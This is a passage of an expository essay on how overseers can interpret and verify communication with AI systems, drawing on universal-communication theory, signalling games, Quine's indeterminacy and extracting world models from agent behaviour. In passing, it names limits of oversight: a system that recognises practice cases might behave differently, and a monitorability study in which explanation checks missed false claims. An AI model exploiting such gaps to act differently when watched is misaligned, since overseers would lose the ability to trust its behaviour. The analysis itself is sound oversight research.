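The number of failures depends on where the right strategy stands on the list. If sensing never errs by chance and takes at most *b* rounds to settle or to notice a failure, the proof gives a limit of

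4*b*(*i* − 1) + 2*b*

errors when strategy *i* is the right one. That is manageable for six interpreters. But the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so a user who tries shorter programs first may have to go through about 2<sup>*k*</sup> of them before reaching one that is *k* bits long. Writing down one of the 479 million one-to-one translations of twelve words takes about 29 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion candidates.

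No method can avoid this overhead in general. Goldreich and colleagues show this with servers that respond only to messages beginning with a password. Each server is helpful, because a user who knew its password could work with it. But a wrong guess gets no response, so it rules out only that one password.

Suppose the password is a random string of ℓ bits and the user fails in every round until it guesses the password. The probability of guessing it in the first *m* rounds is at most *m*/2<sup>ℓ</sup>. With *m* = 2<sup>ℓ−1</sup>, the user therefore has at least an even chance of failing in all *m* rounds, so it fails at least 2<sup>ℓ−2</sup> times on average. For a 20-bit password, this is about 262,000 failures. The bound in the theorem, 2<sup>(ℓ−3)/2</sup>, is still exponential in ℓ but lower, because it also covers goals in which the referee can withhold its verdict for long periods.

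Password-protected servers may seem an unfair test, since their designers usually want to keep strangers out. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, point out that some passwords have another purpose. PostScript printers expect a file to begin with a particular string of characters, which anyone familiar with such printers would know. So they measure how well the user's expectations fit the server's design. Let *Q* be the probability distribution over the users that the server's designer had in mind, and *P* the user's own distribution over the same possibilities. Their agreement is

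α = Σ min(*P*(*u*), *Q*(*u*)),

where the sum runs over all possible users *u*. If the designer had ten equally likely protocols in mind and the user considers a hundred equally likely ones that include those ten, then α = 10 × 1/100 = 0.1. A user who draws protocols at random from the hundred will need ten attempts on average to find one of the ten. Juba and Sudan prove that the time needed is polynomial in *T*/α, where *T* is the average time the server takes with the users it was meant for. A good guess about how the partner communicates can therefore replace a great deal of searching. The theory offers no way of finding a good guess, though, and an overseer has least to go on where an AI system's categories are least like human ones.

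### Simple goals as online learning

Goldreich and colleagues conjectured that a universal strategy could be much faster for simple tasks. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, confirmed this for some tasks in which each attempt lasts one round and sensing gives immediate feedback.

In online learning, an algorithm faces an endless series of trials. In each trial, it receives an input *x*, predicts the value *f*(*x*) of an unknown function *f* from a known class, and finds out whether the prediction was right. Its mistake bound *m* is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make on any sequence of inputs. Communication fits this model if the input is the incoming message, the prediction is the user's reply, *f* is a strategy that works with the server, and the feedback is the sensing verdict. Juba and Vempala prove that a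 learner with a mistake bound of *m* then gives a universal strategy that makes at most *m* + 1 errors. The extra error arises because safe sensing may miss a failure that never recurs. Conversely, a universal strategy that makes at most *m* errors gives a learner with a mistake bound of *m*.

The learner only has to revise its hypothesis after a failure. A success doesn't show that the learner has found *f*, because several replies may serve the goal equally well, and sensing may accept a reply that differs from the one *f* would have given.

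Faster learning is possible because one failure can rule out many strategies. Suppose the user has 1,024 candidate strategies, each of which produces a yes or no reply in every round. If the user always gives the most common reply among the remaining candidates, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the user makes at most 10 mistakes. Trying the candidates one by one could lead to 1,023 mistakes. However, the user has to work out the reply of every remaining candidate in each round, which is impossible for very long lists.

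Juba and Vempala avoid this for linear threshold strategies, which multiply each of *n* incoming numbers by a weight and reply 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Each mistake gives the user an inequality that the right weights satisfy and the current guess does not, so the user can rule out part of the space of possible weights without listing them. The number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of *n*²(*b* + log *n*), where *b* measures the size of the weights. With ten inputs, and whole-number weights and thresholds between −511 and 511, there are about 10<sup>33</sup> combinations, but *b* is 8 and the expression is only about 1,100.

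The advantage shrinks when many replies are possible. A user who wrongly answers yes learns that the answer was no, but one who chooses wrongly among a million replies still has 999,999 to consider. Juba and Vempala describe tasks in which any user makes at least half as many errors, in the worst case, as there are possible replies. For example, suppose the user receives a string of 20 bits and must reply with the 20-bit string that an unknown linear rule produces from it. A user who learns only whether the whole reply was right may make about 524,000 errors before succeeding. If the feedback also identifies one wrong bit in each failed reply, a user can succeed after at most 400 errors. Even with yes-or-no replies, standard assumptions in cryptography imply that many natural classes of strategies have no efficient universal user.

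More detailed feedback helps the customer in the bar too. She failed five times when she dropped one interpreter at a time. If she also crossed off every other interpreter that would have made the same mistake, she would fail four times. If she noted which drink each word brought, she would fail only twice, because she would learn on the first evening that *acqua* is water. A protocol violation can provide this kind of detail, since it often shows which word the learner has misread.

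### What the user ends up knowing

These theorems guarantee that the user achieves its goal, but not that it finds the right interpreter. In the proof, the user may keep an earlier strategy forever if sensing never rejects it. Suppose that from the fourth evening on, the customer wants only water. She then keeps the third interpreter, which correctly pairs water with *acqua* but swaps the other two words, beer and wine. She always gets what she wants, so even perfect sensing never rejects this interpreter.

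Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, doesn't regard this as a defect. A tourist who asks for directions in an unknown language won't learn words that don't come up, but the communication succeeds if the tourist reaches the destination. In their early draft, Juba and Sudan consider two speakers, one of whom uses *left* to mean *right*, *clockwise* to mean *counter-clockwise*, and so on. If nothing in their conversation exposes the swap, the conversation makes perfect sense to both. Juba and Sudan conclude that a theory without an outside interpreter has to count an exchange as a success if nobody can distinguish it from one.

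In Goldreich and colleagues' theory, whether a translator is good also depends on the user, the server and the goal. An invertible function *f* from one language to another is a good translator if the user achieves the goal with the server by applying *f* to every outgoing message and its inverse to every incoming one. A translator that is good for ordering water may therefore be bad for ordering wine.

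For some goals the user needs no sensing. Goldreich and colleagues consider tasks in which the server has to produce the right result at some point in each session and wrong results do no harm. The user can then try more strategies in each session than in the last, and from some session on, one of them will always work. The customer could say all three words every evening, drink what she wanted and leave the rest, and so succeed every time without learning what any of the words meant.

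An overseer who wants to learn a category therefore has to choose a goal that someone who misreads the category can't achieve. If the customer keeps ordering all three drinks, one at a time, only the sixth interpreter succeeds. Such a goal is easy to choose with three known drinks, but with an AI system whose categories are unfamiliar, the overseer would have to choose tasks without knowing which distinctions they need to test.

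### When people can't judge the result

The customer can taste whether she has a beer, but an overseer may have no direct way to check the answer to a question that nobody can answer unaided. Juba and Sudan began with this situation, in which a user with limited computing power wants a more powerful server to answer a hard yes-or-no problem. For sensing, they use an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions and accepts a false claim only with small probability. Because the proof protects the user against a prover who lies, it also protects against one the user has misunderstood.

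People can sometimes check a claim that they can't judge directly. For example, a customer can't tell two wines apart, but a waiter claims that he can. She secretly pours one of them, and he tastes it and says one of two Italian words. She doesn't know which word goes with which bottle, so there are two possible interpreters, one for each way of matching the words to the bottles. She tries one for ten glasses and, if it fails, the other for ten more. If the waiter can distinguish the wines and always uses the same word for each, his answers will all be correct under one of the interpreters. If he is guessing, each interpreter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so he fools her with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The test doesn't reveal whether he goes by taste, smell or colour.

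Juba and Sudan prove that, with a helpful and sufficiently powerful server, this approach works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. One example is working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. They also prove that the approach doesn't extend to problems outside PSPACE if the possible servers include every efficiently computable recoding of each server's language. For any such problem and any user, some server would then be helpful to somebody else but mislead this user.

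Goldreich and colleagues discuss another form of sensing, the program checker. It tests a program's answer to one question by asking the program related questions and comparing the answers. This works only if earlier questions don't influence later answers, which the user can ensure by resetting the server before each question. Program checkers exist for some problems that most researchers believe lie outside PSPACE, so the ability to reset the server probably extends what a user can verify. An overseer can often reset a trained model by starting a new conversation. But both interactive proofs and program checkers require a precisely stated problem with a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has defined a sensible business plan or a fair summary in that way.

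Practice on small cases is less demanding. Goldreich and colleagues show that a user who can invent its own test cases and reset the server can discover bad strategies early, while making few mistakes on real work. In their theorem, though, sensing still operates on the large cases. If an overseer can judge only the small ones, an interpreter that fails only on large ones will go undetected. The server must also behave the same way during practice as on real work, and an AI system that could recognise a practice case might not. The overseer could instead wait for results, but the simple universal strategy can keep making mistakes until they arrive, so a long delay can lead to many mistakes.

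Goldreich and colleagues prove that when the class of helpful servers is broad, an overseer can't manage with weaker sensing by assuming that the system is trying to help. Suppose some unhelpful server could fool the sensing function. One could then build a second server that behaves like the first when messages are short and gives real help when they begin with a long run of padding. The second server is helpful, because a user who adds the padding can achieve the goal with it, but it fools everyone who sends short messages. So sensing that is reliable with every helpful server in a broad class, and that detects failures within a fixed time, is also reliable with unhelpful ones, apart from a somewhat higher chance of error. An overseer who accepts any answer that sounds convincing doesn't have sensing of this kind, even if somebody else could use the system well.

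## When both sides succeed and still mean different things

The customer who ordered only water never noticed that she had mixed up beer and wine, but she would have found out if she had ordered beer once. Other mistakes go unnoticed however often the same task is repeated. This can happen because a protocol treats two words exactly alike, or because the parties interpret the signals differently but their interpretations happen to be compatible.

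### The symmetry argument

A symmetry of a protocol is a relabelling of its words that leaves the set of allowed interactions unchanged. Suppose the customer and the waiter share several tasks, numbered *k* = 1, 2 and so on. Write P<sub>k</sub> for her protocol in task *k* and P′<sub>k</sub> for his. Let τ be the correct one-to-one translation from his words to hers, so that for every task

Int(P<sub>k</sub>) = τ(Int(P′<sub>k</sub>)).

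Now take a relabelling σ of his words that is a symmetry of all his protocols. If he relabels his words first and then translates them, he gets

τ(σ(Int(P′<sub>k</sub>))) = τ(Int(P′<sub>k</sub>)) = Int(P<sub>k</sub>).

The combined translation τσ therefore fits every task as well as τ does. The reverse also holds. Suppose τ* is another one-to-one translation that fits every task. Applying τ* and then undoing τ relabels his words, and

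τ<sup>−1</sup>(τ*(Int(P′<sub>k</sub>))) = τ<sup>−1</sup>(Int(P<sub>k</sub>)) = Int(P′<sub>k</sub>),

so this relabelling is a symmetry of every protocol. The translations that fit all the tasks are thus the correct one and its variants under the symmetries that all the protocols share. There are as many of them as there are shared symmetries, counting the relabelling that changes nothing.

A learner who looks only for broken rules can narrow the possibilities to this set but no further. Chocron and Schorlemmer avoid the problem in their experiments by assuming that only one translation fits once the agents have done many tasks. This assumption is mild for protocols made of random rules, which seldom treat two words exactly alike for long. It is less safe for protocols people write, because menus, forms and price lists are full of words that play the same role.

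### A pint or a half pint

The drinks protocols have a symmetry of this kind. In the version where both parties rule out ordering beer and wine together, which makes the protocols compatible, the waiter has one rule about *media* (a pint) and one about *piccola* (a half pint). Both rules let the customer name the size only directly after *tipo*, so swapping the two words changes nothing. No other swap works, because every other word has its own role, so only two of the 5,040 ways to pair seven words with seven words fit.

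Suppose the waiter asks *da bere*, the customer says *beer*, he asks *tipo*, and she says *pint*. He takes this to mean *piccola* and pours a half pint. Both have followed their protocols to the end. She can see that the glass is too small, but the protocols cover only words and include no message for reporting it.

If the waiter starts with equal confidence in the two readings, he never gets a reason to prefer one, because the rules exclude both sizes or neither. He breaks the tie at random each evening, and about half the pints come out small. A dictionary could make matters worse. Chocron and Schorlemmer point out that a dictionary might translate *media* as "half" or "medium". A waiter who relied on it could pair *media* with *half pint* and keep making that mistake however many evenings he worked.

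A different task can rule out the wrong translation. Suppose the bar also holds an afternoon tasting where nobody may order a pint, and both parties' protocols include this rule. When the customer says *half pint* there, the waiter can exclude *media* as its translation. Swapping the two words would turn the ban on pints into a ban on half pints, so the swap is not a symmetry of the tasting protocol, and only the correct translation fits both tasks.

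The simple learner described earlier would still learn only what *half pint* means. Nobody says *pint* at the tasting, so his two readings of that word stay tied. To choose between them, he has to reason that each word has only one counterpart, so if *half pint* is *piccola*, *pint* must be *media*. Longer lists need more tasks. Five beers with the same role in the protocol leave 5! = 120 possible translations, and a task that singles out one of them still leaves 4! = 24.

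### Beer and wine

This learner may be unable to tell beer from wine, even though the two are not interchangeable. Their rules differ only in that an order for beer obliges the waiter to ask about the size before the interaction ends, and no single message can break that rule.

Suppose he has the two words swapped. She says *wine*, he understands *birra*, and he asks *tipo*. Her protocol allows a question about size, so she can accept it and stop there. Both protocols are satisfied, but she is about to get a beer instead of wine. Another evening she says *beer*, he understands *vino*, and he stops talking. His protocol is satisfied but hers is not, because he never asked about the size.

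So only she notices the mistake, even though he is the one who needs to correct his reading. She can't even be sure that he is at fault, since she may have misread something he said.

Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest, as future work, that agents could tell each other whether they have finished a task successfully. If the waiter had every other word right, one report of failure after an order for beer would be enough. An agreed limit on the length of an interaction would also help. With only two messages, there is no room for a question about the size of a beer, so a customer who says *wine* in reply to *da bere* can't mean *birra*. But she would never say *beer* in so short an exchange, so for that word the waiter again has to assume that each word has one counterpart. Shared symmetries limit what anyone can learn from the protocols, and a particular learner may learn less than that.

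### Pairs that mirror each other

A reliable sign of success would have helped the waiter with both pairs of words, but it doesn't guarantee shared meanings. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2025) distinguishes understanding each other well enough for a task from having similar concepts. A travel agent and a client may agree on what "low cost" means for a holiday but disagree about what it means for a car. The paper proposes using success at a task that requires cooperation as an indirect measure of understanding when nobody can inspect the parties' concepts.

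*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a signalling game whose two players are in separate environments. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver hears the signal and opens or closes a switch. The sender can't see the switch, and the receiver can't see the light. They share only the signal and a reward, which is 1 if the act suits the light and −1 if it doesn't. Neither knows in advance which act suits which light. The game is an extreme model of parties that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

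Every agent plays both roles at different times. It keeps separate records of how much reward each signal has earned when sent in each state and how much each act has earned in response to each signal. It invents signals when it needs them and forgets those it hasn't used for 20 episodes. The agents played 10,000 episodes, then another 10,000 with new partners, and Kondylidis and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Alignment measures how similarly the agents use the signals.

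| Agents in the first phase | Reward | Alignment | Change in the second phase | Final reward | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 0.68 | Those two start to interact | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The pairs coordinated perfectly, but their average alignment was only 0.48 because the two agents used the signals in the same way in some runs and in exactly opposite ways in others. Kondylidis and colleagues put each group at 40 per cent of the runs, although the spread of the alignment scores suggests that both were closer to half.

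For the opposite case, suppose a red light calls for opening the switch and a green one for closing it, and call the signals *ba* and *du*.

| | Sends on red | Sends on green | On hearing *ba* | On hearing *du* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | *ba* | *du* | Closes | Opens |
| Agent B | *du* | *ba* | Opens | Closes |

When A sees red and sends *ba*, B correctly opens the switch. When B sees red and sends *du*, A also correctly opens it. All four cases succeed, yet A would close the switch if it received *ba*, its own message for red. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding. It can mislead an agent about the task as well as about its partner. If A assumes that both agents mean the same thing by *ba*, it will wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch, because it sends *ba* when it sees red and closes the switch when it receives *ba*.

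The misunderstanding persists because A's sending has to match B's reading, and B's sending has to match A's reading, but nothing requires either agent to send and read signals the same way. In effect, the agents build two one-way codes, which match by chance about half the time when there are two signals. With three states and three signals, each direction has six possible codes, so if all were equally likely, the two codes would match completely in only one run in six.

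A third agent, C, supplies the missing connection. B now has to understand both A and C, and it reads a signal the same way whoever sends it, so A and C must send by the same code. Likewise, B and C must share a code for A to understand them, and A and B must share one for C, so all three end up with one code. If C joins only after A and B have mirrored each other, it hears *ba* for red from one and for green from the other, and it can't interpret both correctly.

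The mirrored groups seem to have recovered little. In the three-agent experiment, B and C had never met, and in some runs both mirrored A. When B and C start to interact in such a run, they misread each other every time. Four of the six combinations of sender and receiver still succeed and two fail, so the average reward is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. If half the runs are like this and the rest are perfect, the overall average with no recovery is 0.67. The measured value after 10,000 more episodes was 0.71. Kondylidis and colleagues also ran the experiment with four agents in two groups, where each agent at first interacted only with members of the other group. The same calculation gives 0.67, and they measured 0.68.

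The learning rule partly explains why these agents couldn't repair their codes. They add up rewards over thousands of episodes and stop exploring after the first 5,000. A learner that kept trying alternatives might do better.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared meanings require at least three agents who all interact with one another. They found the same with unequal rewards and with three states and three acts. Their conditions are slightly stricter than necessary, because any two agents with a partner in common must use the same code to send. In a ring of five agents who each talk only to their two neighbours, this is enough to give everyone the same code, even though no three agents all talk to one another. The population must not split into two camps whose members talk only to the other camp.

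The argument relies on full success, on everyone using the same few signals, and on agents reading a signal the same way whoever sends it. With spare signals, A and C could use different ones for red, and B could learn both. An agent that remembered each partner separately could have a different code with each, as people sometimes do and as an AI system with a memory of its users might. The argument also relies on the two environments being separate. A sender who could see the switch would learn which act suits which light, and could then notice that it reads *ba* differently from how it uses it.

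### The picture game

Two parties may share a code completely and still not mean by it what an observer supposes. The best-known example comes from a game that Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni introduced in 2017. Two neural networks look at the same two photographs, which show different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which photograph is the target and picks one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver sees the symbol and the photographs, in random order, and guesses the target. Both get a reward if the guess is right. In a harder version, the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should encourage the networks to communicate about kinds of thing rather than details of a particular photograph.

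Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions with photographs of 463 kinds of thing and a list of 100 symbols. For each agent, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in its internal representation, then compared these similarities between the two agents and with those in the input. The input came from a vision network trained to recognise objects, so it already represented photographs of the same kind of thing as similar.

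After successful training on the easier version of the game, each agent's similarities between photographs correlated at 0.98 with the other agent's, but at only 0.33 with those of the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. Photographs of the same kind of thing became less alike. This counts against a harmless explanation that Bouchacourt and Baroni considered, that the agents had merely stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it. That should have made such photographs more alike.

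As an extreme test, they replaced the photographs with random noise. The table gives the percentage of successful rounds for the best run of each type; guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

When the other noise image became the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The symbols therefore seem to mark a comparison between the two images, something like "the one with more of this property", rather than a kind of object.

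Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents don't capture conceptual properties at all. That is a little too strong, since the agents could not succeed 83 per cent of the time with different photographs without using something that two pictures of beavers have in common. But an observer who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that the same code worked for noise. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) also points out that when models take their input from a fixed vision network, we can learn how the code relates to that input, but not how the agents come to see it.

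Later work explains why such codes can succeed. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) notes that agents can win by sending something like a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the raw pixels. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves that a code can be optimal for picking a target even if the pictures that share a message have nothing in common. Suppose a sender randomly assigns every possible picture to one of 100 symbols, in equal shares, and the receiver knows the list. If the receiver must pick the target from two randomly chosen pictures, the two share a symbol only one time in 100, and the receiver then has to guess. The pair therefore succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time with a meaningless code.

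Ben Zion and colleagues show that the result changes if the receiver has to reconstruct the picture and loses points according to how far off it is. The receiver's best reply to a message *m* is the average of all the pictures that share it. The expected loss is then

Σ P(*m*) × Var(*X* | *m*),

where P(*m*) is the probability of the message and Var(*X* | *m*) measures how much the pictures *X* that share it differ. To reduce the loss, the sender has to give similar pictures the same message.

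They tested this with images of coloured shapes. Agents trained to pick a target found it among 41 candidates 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents trained to reconstruct images. But the reconstructing agents were better at using the same message for similar images. Their images that shared a message differed 48 per cent less than they would have if the messages had been shuffled. For the agents trained to pick, the reduction was 18 per cent, so even their code was not arbitrary in practice. "Similar" here means close in numerical distance, which need not match what a person finds similar.

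Reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models trained to describe another model's internal activity: one explains the activity in English, and the other reconstructs the activity from that explanation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructing model to judge rival explanations. This method picked the right explanation over explanations of activity from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But training had never required an explanation to rule anything out, and when the rival was a fluent copy with one false claim, the method picked the right one only 60.2 per cent of the time, in 35 comparisons with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

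Having an uninvolved model reword the explanations made little difference, so a private code doesn't seem to be the cause. Denamganaï tested only one released system, and only on claims that could be checked from the conversation. The test also treats the system's explanation as correct, so errors in that explanation would affect the score.

Agents built on language models already use human words when they enter such games. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that they succeed in reference games without forming "conceptual pacts", the agreements that people make with a particular partner about how to describe a thing. According to *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Kouwenhoven and colleagues found in 2025 that mixed groups of people and language models developed conventions closer to human ones.

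### Quine's rabbit

The noise test exposed a faulty translation that the scores alone would have supported. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, however, that some rival translations would survive every test. In his thought experiment, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says *gavagai*. The translator writes down "rabbit", then checks the guess by asking *gavagai?* on other occasions and noting whether the speaker agrees. For Quine, the speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree are all the evidence there is.

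Now suppose another translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's answers support both translations equally. Pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this *gavagai* is the same as that one would help only if the translator knew the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If the expression used instead means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes also fits "rabbit part".

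The translator who prefers "rabbit parts" has changed two dictionary entries so that the changes cancel out. Swapping *media* and *piccola* throughout likewise leaves the drinks protocol unchanged, but the customer in the bar wanted a particular size, and tasting the drink or looking at the glass would show which. Quine, by contrast, claims that rival dictionaries fit everything a speaker would say in any situation, and that there is then no fact about which is correct.

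Philosophers still disagree about the example. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor looked for more elaborate questions that would distinguish the rival interpretations. Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway replied that a translator can always adjust the dictionary again, even if doing so means attributing strange beliefs to the speaker.

Quine had another argument that doesn't rely on the rabbit example. A body of evidence always fits more than one theory, because a scientist can keep a hypothesis that seems to fail by changing some other assumption. Suppose theories A and B agree about every observation. Two translators both believe A, and both have matched all the speaker's sentences about what is in view. One can still interpret the speaker as believing A and the other as believing B.

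Noam Chomsky objected that this is the ordinary situation in science. Theories in physics also go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that translation can still vary after we have chosen a theory of nature and so settled the physical facts. Robert Kirk countered that this assumes what the rabbit example was supposed to show, that agreement and disagreement are the only facts relevant to translation. Someone who rejects that assumption can look for evidence elsewhere, for example in the speaker's history or brain. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object to the conclusion itself, because it implies that even speakers have no definite knowledge of what they mean by their own words.

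### Simplicity, naturalness and charity

Quine thought translation was possible in practice. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts, he expected a working linguist to follow an implicit maxim and choose "rabbit", and denied only that the choice had an objective basis. His critics reply that such principles are part of what makes an interpretation correct.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, made charity the main principle of interpretation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, charity has two parts. Coherence means finding the speaker's beliefs largely consistent with each other, and correspondence means finding them largely true by the interpreter's own standards. Charity matters because whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the person believes. If we assume that the speaker can see the rabbit and believes what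 we would believe about it, we can work out what the sentence means. Davidson still accepted that several interpretations could be equally good.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked more generally how the physical facts about an imaginary man named Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. Unlike Quine's translator, Lewis's interpreter can look inside the person, and knows Karl's whole physical history and the state of every particle in him. But a physical description doesn't include beliefs, desires or meanings, so Lewis proposes six principles that connect them to the physical facts.

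| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to do so |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
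| Triangle | He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or ours |

Under Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter looks for one method of reasoning that would lead us to our beliefs given our evidence, and Karl to his beliefs given his. Karl doesn't have to be right, and the interpreter should therefore attribute to him the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. Generativity, the appeal to simplicity, counts against a dictionary that needs a special adjustment for every awkward question.

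Lewis thought that Davidson's method, which balances charity against simplicity, relied too much on what people say. He preferred to first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does and all the evidence Karl has had, and then work out what Karl's sentences mean.

Lewis also conceded part of Quine's case, that even if we know when each of Karl's sentences is true, we may not be able to settle what the words refer to. A second kind of indeterminacy can arise when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo,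 and it is more a statement of faith than an argument.

Lewis later added a principle of naturalness, which philosophers call reference magnetism. If two interpretations fit equally well, the better one gives words meanings that follow real divisions in the world. "Rabbit" is then a better translation than "rabbit until 2030 and hare afterwards", even though both fit everything anyone has said so far. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he also admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind of being and is not unique.

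### What more data can settle

More rounds of the same task help when a word is rare or when the parties have misunderstood each other by chance. They can't resolve an ambiguity caused by a symmetry of the task, and in a pair of mirrored agents every further success reinforces the mistake. Resolving such an ambiguity requires different data, from another task, a view of the outcome or another partner. If two readings of the speaker's words imply the same behaviour in every situation, behavioural data can't distinguish them. One then has to choose by simplicity, naturalness or charity, or accept, with Quine, that there is no fact about which reading is correct.

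The least troubling case for an overseer is when two interpretations of an AI system's category agree about everything the system would ever do, because the overseer can use either to predict its behaviour. Two interpretations are dangerous when they agree on every task the overseer has tried but differ on one that nobody has tried yet. The overseer can't distinguish this case from the harmless one using the results so far.

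The principle of charity is a doubtful guide here, because it leads interpreters to expect concepts like their own. In the picture game, it would have supported reading the symbols as standing for beavers and bayonets, which fitted the scores until someone tested the game with noise instead of pictures.

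## What behaviour reveals about an agent's internal model

An overseer who wants to predict how a system will act in an untested situation can study its world model, which is its representation of how the environment changes and responds to actions. The overseer infers this model from the system's choices, without having to interpret its messages or ask it to describe the model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals has learned an accurate model of its environment. The paper also gives an algorithm that can extract this model from the agent's choices. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an agent could simply perceive and react, because the world is its own best model. The 2025 proof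 rules this out for general agents.

### Goals and competence

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The agent can see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

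Suppose the Italian bar has a robot waiter. In state *s*, it stands at the counter with a full tray. Action *a* is to carry the tray to the tables by the short route, past the kitchen door. Outcome *s*′ is that it spills something on the way, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues write goals in the same temporal logic used for the drinks protocols. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a chain of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the chain. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several chains. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

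An agent counts as competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

A regret bound of δ = 0.2 means that the agent's chance of success must be at least 80 per cent of the best achievable chance, which may be low if the goal is hard. The definition does not specify how the agent works or how it was trained.

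### Extracting a probability from choices

To find out the robot's chance of spilling, the overseer gives it a goal with two options:

- ring the bell, then cross by the short route ten times with at most *k* spills; or
- flash the lamp, then cross by the short route ten times with more than *k* spills.

The robot can't start both ways, so its first move shows which option it has chosen. The overseer repeats the query with different values of *k*.

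| *k* | Chance of at most *k* spills | Chance of more than *k* spills | Best first move | Moves allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Lamp | Lamp |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Lamp | Lamp |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Lamp | Either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Bell | Either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Bell | Bell |

An optimal robot switches from the lamp to the bell at *k* = 3, which is the median number of spills in ten crossings. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.3. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from *k*, which would give 0.25, but the difference disappears as the number of crossings grows.) The overseer never has to watch a crossing, because each query is in effect a bet, and the robot's first move reveals which side it has chosen.

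A less competent robot's behaviour gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. If δ is 0.2, it still has to switch at exactly 3.

By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the overseer obtains the whole model. The theorem limits the error of each estimate P̂ of a true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

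A goal of ten crossings has a depth of 21, with one link for the opening move and two for each crossing. At that depth, the error bound for spills is about 0.15 if the robot is optimal and 0.20 if δ = 0.5. Reducing the error bound to 0.01 requires a depth of about 4,200 for an optimal robot and 42,000 for one with δ = 0.9. So even an agent that usually performs far below the optimum must have an accurate model if it keeps to its regret bound on long enough goals.

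The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If a crossing injures a customer one time in a thousand, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability of injury. A competent agent may therefore know nothing about such accidents. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also notes that agents may need an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed.

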